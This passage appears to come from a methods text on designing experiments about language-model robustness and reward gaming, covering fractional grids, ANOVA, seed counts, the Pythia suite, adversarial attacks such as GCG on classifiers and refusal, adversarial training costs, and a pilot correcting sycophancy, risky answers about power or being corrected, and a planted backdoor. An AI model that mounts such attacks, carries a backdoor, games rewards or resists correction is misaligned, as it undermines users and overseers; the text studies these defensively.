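A fractional grid is safe if the effects that cannot be separated from the ones of interest are negligible. The usual justification is the sparsity of effects principle, described in ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs*: a few main effects and low-order interactions usually matter most, and higher-order interactions are relatively unimportant. Connor and Young (1961), in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels*, also assume that every higher-order interaction is negligible, which lets their designs keep all main effects and two-factor interactions separate.

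For the four factors in robustness and gaming studies, the principle supports resolution V more than resolution IV. Howe and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on the task, and Pan and colleagues found that it depends on the reward, so two-factor interactions are among the effects a study most needs to measure. But with four two-level factors, no half of the grid reaches resolution V. Someone who wants every two-factor interaction without further assumptions should train all 16 combinations.

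A researcher with one specific question can do better by choosing a fraction to suit it. *Fractional Factorial Experiments*, a textbook chapter, describes how to build fractions with as little aliasing as possible between the important effects. To test whether the effect of size depends on the objective, the researcher could choose the four combinations of size, data and breadth for which NDB is +1 and train each under both objectives. In the invented example, the large models average 16% and the small ones 24% under the sound objective, while under the exploitable one they average 48% and 32%. These eight runs recover both effects of size, −8 points under the sound objective and +16 under the exploitable one.

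This design is worse by the usual label, because it has only resolution III. The main effect of size is confounded with the interaction between data and breadth, and the main effects of data and breadth are confounded with interactions in the same way. The design still gives the right answer here because size, data and breadth do not interact in the example. A real study would have to justify that assumption.

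Cook (2022), in *interaction effects*, describes running small experiments in sequence, first testing five factors, then testing the one that matters with four new ones. This uses fewer resources than one large experiment, but it similarly assumes that the discarded factors have no important interactions with the new ones. In the invented example, a researcher who kept only factors with main effects above 5 points would discard size, even though switching to the exploitable objective adds 32 points of gaming in a large model and only 8 in a small one.

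When factors have several levels, regular halves and quarters of the full grid may not exist or may be too large. Levy and colleagues used a D-optimal design, in which an algorithm picks the runs that make the estimates for a stated model as precise as possible overall. They planned 242 runs, enough to estimate all 28 pairwise interactions among their eight factors. A model with all these interactions has 232 parameters, because a factor with *k* levels needs *k* − 1 parameters and an interaction between factors with *k* and *m* levels needs (*k* − 1)(*m* − 1). They ran only 167 combinations, too few to estimate all the interactions.

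The researchers dropped 63 of the planned runs because one technique made no measurable difference to retrieval in an isolated test. Their results show that this is risky because a component's effect in isolation may differ from its effect in the full system.

Some factors cannot be varied independently. If a training mixture consists of web text, code and mathematics, the three shares must add up to one, so raising one means lowering another. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) treat this as the kind of problem food scientists face with recipes, and use models and designs made for proportions. They tested this on an earlier study that had trained 512 small language models on random mixtures of 17 kinds of text. In simulations based on that study's results, well-chosen mixtures recovered the relevant ranking with about a quarter fewer runs. The same constraint applies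 to task breadth when a fixed amount of data has to cover more tasks.

### A replicated half-grid of language models

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a half-grid to test five published improvements to small language models. The baseline had about 51 million parameters, and each run trained on about 300 million tokens of web text. Each improvement was a switch, either on or off:

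- **G** adds a gate that scales the output of the attention layers, and pays for it by narrowing other layers.
- **M** replaces the usual optimiser with one called Muon for most of the weights.
- **S** adds normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range.
- **E** adds mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token.
- **H** replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer with a running memory.

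He trained the 16 of the 32 combinations that have an odd number of switches on, which form a half-grid of resolution V. He used two seeds for each, for 32 core runs. The outcome was loss on unseen text, where lower is better, so the study measures how well the models predict text and provides no evidence about robustness or gaming.

| Switch | Average change in loss when on |
|---|---|
| E | −0.0983 |
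| M | −0.0506 |
| H | −0.0365 |
| S | −0.0194 |
| G | +0.0018 |

Under the study's assumptions about noise, effects beyond ±0.0043 are unlikely to be due to chance. Six of the ten pairwise contrasts also passed this limit, though the largest was only 0.0122. As in the invented example, a contrast of 0.0122 means that one switch changes the benefit of another by twice that, about 0.024. With both seeds, the model with all five switches on had the lowest loss of the 16.

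Adding a second seed cut the estimate of run noise by a factor of about six. With one seed, the 16 runs are just enough to estimate an average, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions, which leaves none to measure noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and infers the noise from their spread. After setting aside the three largest effects, the median size of the rest is 0.0068. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a standard error of 0.0102 for each effect, which implies run noise of about 0.020. The estimate from the repeated runs was 0.0036. Lenth's method had overestimated the noise because many of the smaller effects it counted as noise were real. Its limits separated only E, M and H from zero, while the limits based on repeats also separated S and several interactions.

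An isolated ablation can give a very different result from an average over combinations. Adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered loss by 0.019 with the one seed tested, about as much as S did on average, but the gate's average effect across the half-grid was +0.0018, too small to distinguish from zero. The half-grid does not include the model with only the other four switches on, so this average does not show that removing the gate from the five-switch model would help.

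Pairwise interactions do not explain the gate's reversal. If they were the only interactions, the published contrasts would imply that adding the gate to the baseline raises loss by about 0.001. The measured change was −0.019, and the gap of 0.02 is more than five times the run noise. Interactions among three or more switches may therefore matter, although the baseline comparison used only one seed. A resolution V design assumes these interactions are negligible, and repeating the same 16 combinations cannot separate them from the effects that share their columns.

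The switches also change more than one thing at a time. E roughly triples the total parameter count, from about 51 million to 161 million, while keeping the number active per token about the same, so it changes model size, as usually defined, as well as design. M includes its own learning rate, and Sengupta did not tune each combination separately.

During development, he also found a fault that let the model see the next token, which made its loss misleadingly low. The fault appeared only at a particular width, so tests on narrower models had missed it. In a study of model size, researchers could mistake a fault like this for an effect of size.

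### Analysis of variance

With many levels or factors, a list of differences becomes hard to read. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) summarises it by dividing the variation between runs among the main effects and interactions. The variation due to an effect is its sum of squares, SS, and its share of the total is called eta squared:

η² = SS of the effect / total SS

In a balanced two-level grid, each sum of squares is the number of runs times the square of the coefficient. In the invented example, the squared coefficients are 4 for size, 25 for data, 1 for breadth, 100 for the objective and 36 for the interaction between size and objective, which add up to 166. The objective therefore explains 60% of the variation, the interaction 22%, data 15%, size 2% and breadth 1%. Size also matters through the interaction, so someone who looked only at the 2% would underestimate its effect.

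These shares have no sign, so they don't show whether a factor raises or lowers gaming. They also depend on the levels the researcher chose. If the two amounts of data were far enough apart to double the effect of data, its share would rise from 15% to 41%, and the objective's would fall from 60% to 41%, even though the objective's effect on gaming hadn't changed.

A large real grid shows the same dependence. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 150 million parameters on seven amounts of Arabic text, from 25 million to 2 billion tokens. They combined each amount with five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, which discourages large weights, for a full grid of 175 runs. The amount of data explained 58.1% of the variation in loss, its interaction with learning rate 37.5%, and learning rate alone 4.4%.

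Most of the interaction came from poor settings, especially the lowest learning rate, which left the model badly undertrained when there was a lot of data. When Jeha and colleagues kept only settings whose average loss was within 9% of the best, data explained at least 94% of the variation. That percentage describes a choice among reasonable settings, while the figure for all the settings describes the range they happened to test.

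Eta squared also gives some credit to chance, particularly for effects with many parameters. In a grid of this shape filled with pure noise, the interaction between data and learning rate would still explain about 14% of the variation on average. Weihrauch and colleagues used omega squared, which subtracts the expected contribution of chance:

ω² = (SS of the effect − *p* × *s*²) / (total SS + *s*²)

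Here *p* is the number of parameters for the effect and *s*² is the noise variance estimated from the residual, the variation the model leaves unexplained. They used the results only to rank the factors, because ANOVA's significance tests assume independent results and they had tested different combinations on the same slides. The correction would change almost nothing for the Arabic grid, because its residual, which contains noise and any three-factor interaction, was below 0.1%.

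Results from a single run per combination are harder to interpret when the residual is large. Jeha and colleagues built a second set of 7 × 5 × 5 grids for models trained on both Arabic and English. In these grids, the first factor was the maximum number of times the model could train on the same Arabic text. For models with 380 million parameters, the three main effects explained about 84% of the variation. For models with 1.43 billion, they explained 12%, pairwise interactions explained about 50%, and the residual was 39%.

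The residual fell to about 4% when the researchers removed five unusually bad combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They attribute the residual to real interactions, which is plausible because it was concentrated in a few settings. But they ran each combination only once, so they could not check whether the same settings would fail with another seed. A few repeats of those settings would have answered this with a small fraction of the compute needed to repeat the whole grid.

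### Grids with missing combinations

Training runs crash, diverge or exceed their time limits, and these failures are seldom random. Suppose that, in the invented example, the two large models trained on little data with the exploitable objective fail to finish, and that their gaming rates would have been 52% and 54%. The remaining large models average 25% and the small models average 28%, so larger size appears to reduce gaming by 3 points, although it actually increases gaming by 4 points on average.

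Fitting the formula to the 14 remaining runs by regression would recover the right effects, because those runs still cover all four pairings of size and objective. If all four large models with the exploitable objective had failed, no analysis could recover the interaction without assumptions about the missing runs.

Small fractional grids have less protection against lost runs. According to Stat-Ease's software manual *Randomized Factorial Designs*, losing one run from a resolution IV design with the minimum number of runs reduces it to resolution III, so the software adds two runs by default.

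Missing combinations in a grid can also distort an ANOVA. In a complete grid, one factor's share of the variance is the same whether the analysis separates two other factors or combines them into one. In Jeha and colleagues' grid for the largest bilingual model, the share for repetition was 19% when they combined learning rate and weight decay and 0.9% when they separated them. Missing combinations are a likely reason for the difference.

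The Arabic grid provides a clearer case. Keeping only settings within 10% of the best left one learning rate with just two of the five weight decays, and weight decay appeared to matter. With an 11% cutoff, the remaining settings formed a complete rectangle again and the effect disappeared. Studies should therefore report which combinations finished and check whether their main effects persist within a complete part of the grid.

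### How many seeds to run

Repeats reduce chance variation, but they cannot remove confounding. Rocke (2025) gives an example in *Fractional Factorial Designs* with four runs of a chemical process. Two runs use 250°C with 1.0% catalyst, and two use 200°C with 1.5%. Although each condition is repeated, we cannot tell whether temperature or catalyst caused any difference in the results. Similarly, if we trained the 18% and 54% systems a hundred times each, we could measure the 36-point gap very precisely but still not know what caused it.

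For a balanced two-level design with *R* runs in total, the standard error of a contrast is

SE = 2σ / √*R*

Sengupta's 32 runs with σ = 0.0036 give 0.0013, as he reports. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires

*R* ≈ (5.6σ / δ)²

If σ is 5 percentage points in the invented example, the 16-combination grid needs roughly the following numbers of runs. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when σ is estimated from few repeats.

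| Effect to detect | Size in points | Total runs | Seeds per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction of size and objective | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Data | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Size under the sound objective | 8 | 25 | 2 |
| Size on average | 4 | 49 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 196 | 12 |

Detecting the 8-point effect of size under the sound objective takes more runs than an effect that large would usually need, because only half the grid uses that objective. Running twelve seeds to detect a 2-point effect of breadth would rarely be worth the money. A study with two or three seeds should report that it could not have reliably detected such an effect, rather than claim that breadth has no effect.

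A pilot study can provide σ, but two runs of one combination give a very poor estimate. Pooling pairs of runs from all 16 combinations gives an estimate to within about 18% (one standard error). Pooling assumes that noise is similar across combinations, which may be false for gaming. Two runs of the same combination with different seeds might have gaming rates of 5% and 90% if only one model finds a loophole. In that case, repeats are most useful for the exploitable objective, and a report should show every seed's result because the average of 47.5% would describe neither model.

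Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between seeds, which requires more seeds to average out. With a gaming rate of 30%, 500 test attempts give a sampling error of about 2 points. If trained models also vary by 4 points from seed to seed, the total noise is about 4.5 points. Ten times as many attempts would lower it only to 4.1 points.

Using the same set of seeds for every combination can also help. In Sengupta's study, models with the same seed saw identical batches of text. If one seed's text produced higher losses for all models, the increase would cancel out when he compared results with a switch on and off. Sharing seeds also means that errors may be correlated across combinations, which his standard errors do not take into account.

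### Dividing a fixed budget

The standard error depends on the total number of runs, not on how the researcher divides them between combinations and repeats. Sengupta could therefore have used his second 16 runs to train the other half of the grid instead of repeating the first, and his estimates would have been equally precise and free of aliasing. He would have had to measure noise less directly, by assuming that interactions of three or more switches are negligible. If this assumption failed, the noise estimate would be too high, whereas in the half-grid the same failure can make the estimated effects wrong. For a new study, this favours completing a small grid first and then repeating some of its combinations.

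Extra levels use runs from the same budget, but two levels cannot reveal a curved effect, such as one that rises and then falls. In Weihrauch and colleagues' study, cancer grading was most accurate with image patches 512 pixels wide, which a comparison of only the smallest and largest patches (224 and 1,024 pixels) would have missed. The following table shows three ways to allocate 48 runs in the invented example if σ is 5 points and the levels are evenly spaced.

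| Layout | Standard error, objective | Standard error, smallest to largest model | Extra runs for measuring noise | Can show a bend in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sizes, 2 amounts of data, 3 seeds | 1.4 | 1.4 | 32 | Neither |
| 3 sizes, 2 amounts of data, 2 seeds | 1.4 | 1.8 | 24 | Size |
| 3 sizes, 4 amounts of data, 1 seed | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0 | Size and data |

Adding a middle size makes a straight-line estimate of the size effect somewhat less precise, because the middle runs add little information about the slope, but it lets the researcher check whether a straight line fits. The second layout is a sensible default for a study of size, since it keeps a direct measure of noise. The first is better for a small effect that theory or earlier results suggest is steady, and the third is better for mapping a curve when a pilot has already shown that noise is low.

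Runs also differ in computing time. Jeha and colleagues report that a monolingual run took about 19 hours for their smallest model and 95 hours for their largest. If noise is the same at both sizes, the most precise comparison for a given total computing time comes from making the number of runs at each size inversely proportional to the square root of the time per run, which here means about nine small runs for every four large ones. But the noise may differ, so a researcher should repeat the largest model's run at least a few times before relying on this ratio.

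## Varying model size on the same training data

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a language model at many sizes, so those studying the effect of size usually use a model suite, a set of models of different sizes that one team trained on the same data with a single documented recipe. A widely used suite is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released it with eight models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It now has ten, the smallest with 14 million.

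### Same text in the same order

Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text. Training took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, for each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps and one after every 1,000 steps. They also published a tool that reproduces the exact text used in each step.

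All the models were trained on the text in the same order, so by step 50,000 each had been trained on the same 105 billion tokens. If the order had varied, a difference between two partly trained models might have come from the documents they had been trained on so far instead of from their size.

A known data order also lets researchers repeat part of a training run with one change. For four of the sizes, Biderman and colleagues started from a checkpoint and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training on the same text, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test of which pronoun a model matches to an occupation, the retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at all four sizes. Comparing models trained on two different collections of text could not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because the collections would have differed in many other ways.

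### Three ways to pair size with data

Researchers who vary model size must also choose how much text to train each model on. For a model of a given size, that choice sets the training compute, by the earlier approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND* for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. Every Pythia model is trained on about 300 billion tokens, so *C* is about 1.8 × 10¹² × *N*. Compute therefore rises 171-fold, from 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the model with 70 million parameters to 2.2 × 10²² for the one with 12 billion. The GPU hours that Biderman and colleagues report rise 142-fold, from 510 to 72,300, so the approximation is reasonable.

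A series of model sizes, each paired with an amount of training data, is sometimes called a ladder. Pythia is an equal-tokens ladder. Researchers could instead keep tokens per parameter or total compute equal. The table compares the three ladders, assuming they all include Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Ladder | Tokens at 70 million parameters | Tokens at 1.4 billion | Tokens at 12 billion | Compute from smallest to largest |
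|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion | Rises 171-fold |
| Equal tokens per parameter | 15 billion | 300 billion | 2.6 trillion | Rises about 29,000-fold |
| Equal compute | 6 trillion | 300 billion | 35 billion | Stays the same |

The equal-tokens ladder shows how results change when a larger model is trained on the same text. It is the only one of the three ladders that varies model size while holding data scale fixed. The ladder with equal tokens per parameter shows what happens when a developer scales up the model and its data together. The equal-compute ladder helps a developer with a fixed compute budget choose between a larger model and more training text.

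These questions can have opposite answers. Suppose an attack's success rate rises by 3 percentage points when model size grows tenfold on fixed data, and falls by 5 points when data grows tenfold at fixed model size. Scaling a model from 70 million to 12 billion parameters would then raise the success rate by 7 points with equal tokens and by 18 points with equal compute, but lower it by 4 points with equal tokens per parameter. A claim that "larger models are easier to attack" therefore means little without a description of how the data changed.

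When models of different sizes train on the same number of tokens, the larger ones are trained less thoroughly because they see fewer tokens per parameter. In Pythia, 300 billion tokens amount to about 4,300 per parameter at 70 million parameters and only 25 at 12 billion. The effect of size may therefore be different after more or less training, which researchers can check using the saved checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues gave several models multiplication questions with four worked examples and measured how much more accurate each model was on the numbers most common in its training text than on the rarest ones. The gaps, in percentage points, were as follows.

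| Training steps | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

After 13,000 training steps, model size seems to matter little. By the end of training, the accuracy of the two larger models depends heavily on how common a number is. The smaller models show only a small gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers, which is partly a floor effect, because a model that can hardly multiply gets both wrong.

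Checkpoints can also approximate the other ladders. For example, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reaches 25 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the finished 12-billion-parameter model, near step 16,700. But this checkpoint is not fully comparable to the finished model, because Pythia's learning rate falls gradually to a tenth of its peak over 143,000 steps and is still close to the peak at step 16,700. A run planned to end at that step would have lowered it by then.

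### What else changes with size

Some settings have to change when a model grows, and others changed in Pythia for practical reasons. Here are five of the ten models.

| Model | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Parameters outside the embeddings | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 0.0010 | 19 million | fp16 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 302 million | fp16 |
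| 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 806 million | bf16 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 1.2 billion | fp16 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 11.3 billion | fp16 |

In Pythia, the peak learning rate falls by a factor of about eight from the smallest model to the largest. Large models usually need lower learning rates, so using the same rate for every size would not have been fairer. But the Pythia models alone aren't enough to determine how much of a trend across sizes comes from the learning rate.

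Depth does not always increase with model size. Between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the models become twice as wide but lose a third of their layers. A behaviour that depends on depth might therefore weaken at 1 billion and recover at 1.4 billion.

The 1-billion model was also trained in bf16, while the others used fp16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits, but bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision. According to EleutherAI's documentation, when this model was trained in fp16, its loss rose suddenly late in training and could not recover. A researcher who finds something odd at 1 billion parameters should check whether the overall trend holds without that model.

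The size comparison also depends on whether the embeddings are counted. These tables, which convert tokens into the network's internal numbers and back, hold almost three-quarters of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model but only about 5% in the largest. The largest model is 171 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, but about 600 times by parameters outside the embeddings, the measure Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

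The first version of the suite had more inconsistencies. Three models used batches twice as large as the other models did, and the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the rest. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to remove these differences.

Using the same setting for every model can still favour some sizes. The shared batch size is four to eight times what developers normally use for models under 1 billion parameters. The researchers saw no training problems from this, and the small models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size. A large disadvantage for the small models is therefore unlikely, at least on ordinary benchmarks.

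### Repeating the runs with new seeds

The original suite has one run per size, so it cannot show how much a result would vary by chance. Training every model on the text in the same order does not help, because any quirk of that order affects them all. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in compute.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new models at each of the five smallest sizes in the Pythia suite (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). With the originals, this gives ten runs per size. Each new run used a different seed, which changed both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

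Accuracy on standard benchmarks was mostly consistent between seeds, but models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 at the end of training. Two models can therefore get similar scores while making different mistakes. In a robustness study, the average attack success rate may be more repeatable than the list of inputs on which the attack worked.

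Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers by comparing each run's accuracy with the average for its size. They found two, both at 410 million parameters, the largest size tested. These were also the only runs with sudden spikes in loss. A researcher who trained just one model at that size would have had a two-in-ten chance of getting an outlier, and might have mistaken a bad run for an effect of size. Two outliers are too few to show that larger models are less stable.

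The new runs also showed that accuracy on some tasks fell late in training for every size except 410 million parameters, and most of all for the smallest models. Some of the advantage of larger models after 300 billion tokens may therefore come from small models getting worse.

There are no repeated runs above 410 million parameters, the range of most interest. At the rates Biderman and colleagues report, nine extra runs at each of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters would take about 37,000 GPU hours in total, and a single repeat of the 12-billion-parameter model would take about twice that.

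### Robustness across Pythia and Qwen2.5

Howe and colleagues made the most extensive use of these models to study robustness. They replaced the output layer of each Pythia model with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model three times over on 20,000 examples of a task. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

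The six classification tasks were labelling film reviews (IMDB), detecting spam (Spam), comparing word lengths (WordLength), deciding whether two passwords are the same (PasswordMatch), choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations (Harmless) and choosing the more helpful of two (Helpful).

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. All the attacks, including GCG, searched within a compute budget for text to add to the prompt.

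For each classification task, they fine-tuned every model size with at least three seeds. They pretrained each size only once, so the spread between seeds leaves out the kind of variation between pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues measured. An unusual result at one size could still come from its single pretraining run.

Larger Pythia models were more robust on IMDB, but not reliably on Spam and not visibly on WordLength. Qwen2.5 models gained some robustness with size on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Howe and colleagues did not run the other two tasks on Qwen2.5. Differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the Qwen2.5 models covered a narrower range of sizes. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set, much of it written by larger models, is another part of the reason.

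On StrongREJECT, every increase in size made the models more robust. But these chat models had undergone safety training, while the classifiers had not. The researchers think larger models learn more from safety training, which would mean that the effect of size depends on training. Comparing the chat models with the classifiers cannot confirm this, because the two groups were also tested on different tasks.

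The results were more regular when they varied the attacker's budget. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent on the search, they found that the odds of success roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ × κᵃ

so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. With *a* = 0.5, for example, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time would succeed about 14% of the time after doubling its compute. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, *a* was smaller for larger models, so extra search gained the attacker less. There were exceptions. On WordLength, larger models gave up more ground to extra random search.

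### Training against attacks

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples with the correct labels. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data.

This worked at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more compute overall, because each round takes more compute on a larger model.

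The recipe changed with size, however. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, the researchers planned 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and 5 for the largest. They also made the attacks used for training stronger from round to round. In round *r* of *R*, the search ran for

*k* = 8 + 56 × *r* / *R*

steps. By the fifth round, the largest model was training on attacks that had run for 64 steps, while the smallest was training on attacks that had run for about 13. The larger model may have needed fewer examples partly because its examples were harder. A cleaner comparison would use the same sequence of attack strengths at every size, even though this would cost far more for the large models.

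The benefit of size also depended on how the test attack differed from the training attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the added text from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while small ones often improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model was reliably robust, though they tested this with only one seed. When they trained the models only on random search attacks and tested them with a stronger search attack, small models benefited more than large ones.

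At each model size the researchers studied, when a defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate with less than double the compute. The attacker therefore had the advantage by this measure, but attacks on larger models required more compute relative to defence. The researchers suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but that means extrapolating beyond the models they tested.

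### How fast the cost of defence grows

"More compute" could mean slightly more or a hundred times more. In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Canale used Howe and colleagues' public data to estimate the rate. Canale registered the analysis code and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives an attractive answer.

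The analysis covers eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each run on Spam, Canale added up the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. The model's accuracy on clean inputs also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. If *B* is this cost, the fitted relation is

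*B* = constant × *N*^α

with α = 0.60 and a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its defence would cost about 33 times as much. Pretraining compute grows 340-fold over the same range. Defence therefore takes a shrinking share of it, from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models cost more to defend, since their comparison was in total compute.

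Whether an exponent of 0.60 is favorable depends on the ladder. On an equal-tokens ladder, pretraining compute is proportional to *N*, so any exponent below 1 means a falling share of that compute. With equal tokens per parameter, pretraining compute grows as *N*², and with equal compute it does not grow at all. The exponent might also differ on those two ladders, because the models would have trained on different amounts of text.

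Other choices changed the estimate, but it stayed below 1. Counting only parameters outside the embeddings gave 0.45. The estimates for IMDB, PasswordMatch and WordLength were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the WordLength interval was too wide to meet the registered standard for a conclusion. With adversarial training on random search alone, no model reached the 10% target against the stronger attack, so no exponent could be estimated. The result therefore applies to a particular defence and range of model sizes.

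The main weakness is that the recipe changed across model sizes. Canale thinks the long, gentle schedule probably inflated the costs of small models, which would make the exponent too low. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds. Their estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this happened. Each model size also had only two seeds on Spam.

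### A pilot with one recipe at every size

Canale also ran a preregistered pilot to avoid this problem. It used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and corrected each with the same fine-tuning recipe, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. The pilot measured how many training examples each model needed to reach a target, then converted that number into compute. Since compute per example is proportional to *N*, the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus one.

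| Problem corrected | Target | Compute exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) |
| Choosing risky answers about power, wealth, survival or being corrected | At most 5% | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) |

The cost grew more slowly than model size for false and risky answers, but the pilot was inconclusive about whether it did so for agreement with the user.

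The result for false answers depends largely on the models' starting rates. Before correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, but the interval was too wide to support a conclusion. An absolute target credits a model for ability it had before correction, which resembles the problem of scoring attacks on inputs that a model had already got wrong.

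The agreement result shows why the largest model size needs repeated runs. The plan allowed for three seeds at most sizes but only one at 72 billion parameters. That run hovered around the target and met it only at the largest amount of training, which suggested that the training needed rose sharply at this size. Canale then added two more seeds, and both reached the target within 256 examples, as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had.

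A fourth test involved a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In chat models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 128 to 256 safety training examples removed the backdoor at every size if the defender knew the trigger. If the defender didn't know it, 4,096 examples failed to remove the backdoor at four of the five sizes. The backdoor sat in a frozen set of added weights that the safety training could counteract but not change, so the results may reflect the set-up more than model size.

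Models may also improve their scores on the pilot's multiple-choice questions by learning the format, and the costs exclude the work of finding failures to correct. Qwen2.5's pretraining settings differ between sizes and its training data is undisclosed, so applying the same correction recipe to every size still cannot isolate the effect of size as well as Pythia does. The trends may also not continue at larger sizes. When Canale fitted only the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent for false answers rose from −0.05 to 0.63.

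A preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, again found exponents below 1, with −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky answers. The exponent for risky answers depended heavily on the smallest model, which lost general ability during the correction and never met the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

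## Varying the amount of data at a fixed model size

Training a model on "more data" can mean using more distinct examples, training for more steps, or going through the same examples more times. Researchers cannot vary these three quantities independently. If *U* is the number of distinct examples, *E* the number of passes through them (also called epochs), *S* the number of steps and *b* the number of examples in each step, then

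*U* × *E* = *S* × *b*

Once the batch size *b* is fixed, any two of the other three quantities determine the third. The invented case below uses 100 examples per step.

| Run | Distinct examples | Steps | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Fewer examples, same steps | 250,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Fewer examples, same passes | 250,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Same examples, more steps | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4 |

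Every other run differs from the reference in at least two columns. Changing the batch size as well would not help much, because larger batches mean fewer weight updates for the same number of examples.

Researchers therefore have to decide whether the number of training steps or the number of passes over the data may change with the dataset's size. Keeping the steps fixed shows whether new examples help more than repeats of old ones. Keeping the passes fixed shows what happens when a developer collects more data and trains for longer to use it. Fixing the steps isolates data scale better because the computation and the learning-rate schedule stay the same.

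### Nested subsets with a fixed number of steps

A researcher can vary the amount of data by shuffling the full training set once and taking the first quarter, the first half and the whole of it. They then train a new model on each set, with the same model size, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule, and test all the models on the same unseen items.

The subsets are nested, meaning each one contains all the smaller ones. If the researcher drew each subset separately, the models might differ because one draw happened to contain better examples. With nesting, however, any oddity in the smallest subset affects every model. Repeating the procedure with a second shuffle would show how much the choice of examples matters.

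Training sets of different sizes should keep related examples together and draw on the same mix of sources. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of brain activity from more than 200 source datasets. They made six nested training sets, from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings, adding all of a participant's recordings at once and taking the same fraction of participants from every source. Brain-scan collections usually grow by adding new hospitals and scanners, so without even sampling across sources, the larger sets would also have been more varied. For text, this approach would mean keeping near-copies of a document together and preserving the shares of web pages, books and code.

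### What repetition does

When the number of training steps is fixed, a model trained on a smaller subset repeats its examples more often. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues studied how this repetition affects language models in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (first released in 2023; journal version 2025). They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the number of distinct tokens, using nested subsets and reshuffling the data after each pass.

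Repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to four passes. The differences in loss were negligible, and the models did about equally well on other language tasks. With more passes, the benefit of repetition shrank, and by about 40 passes further repetition added nothing.

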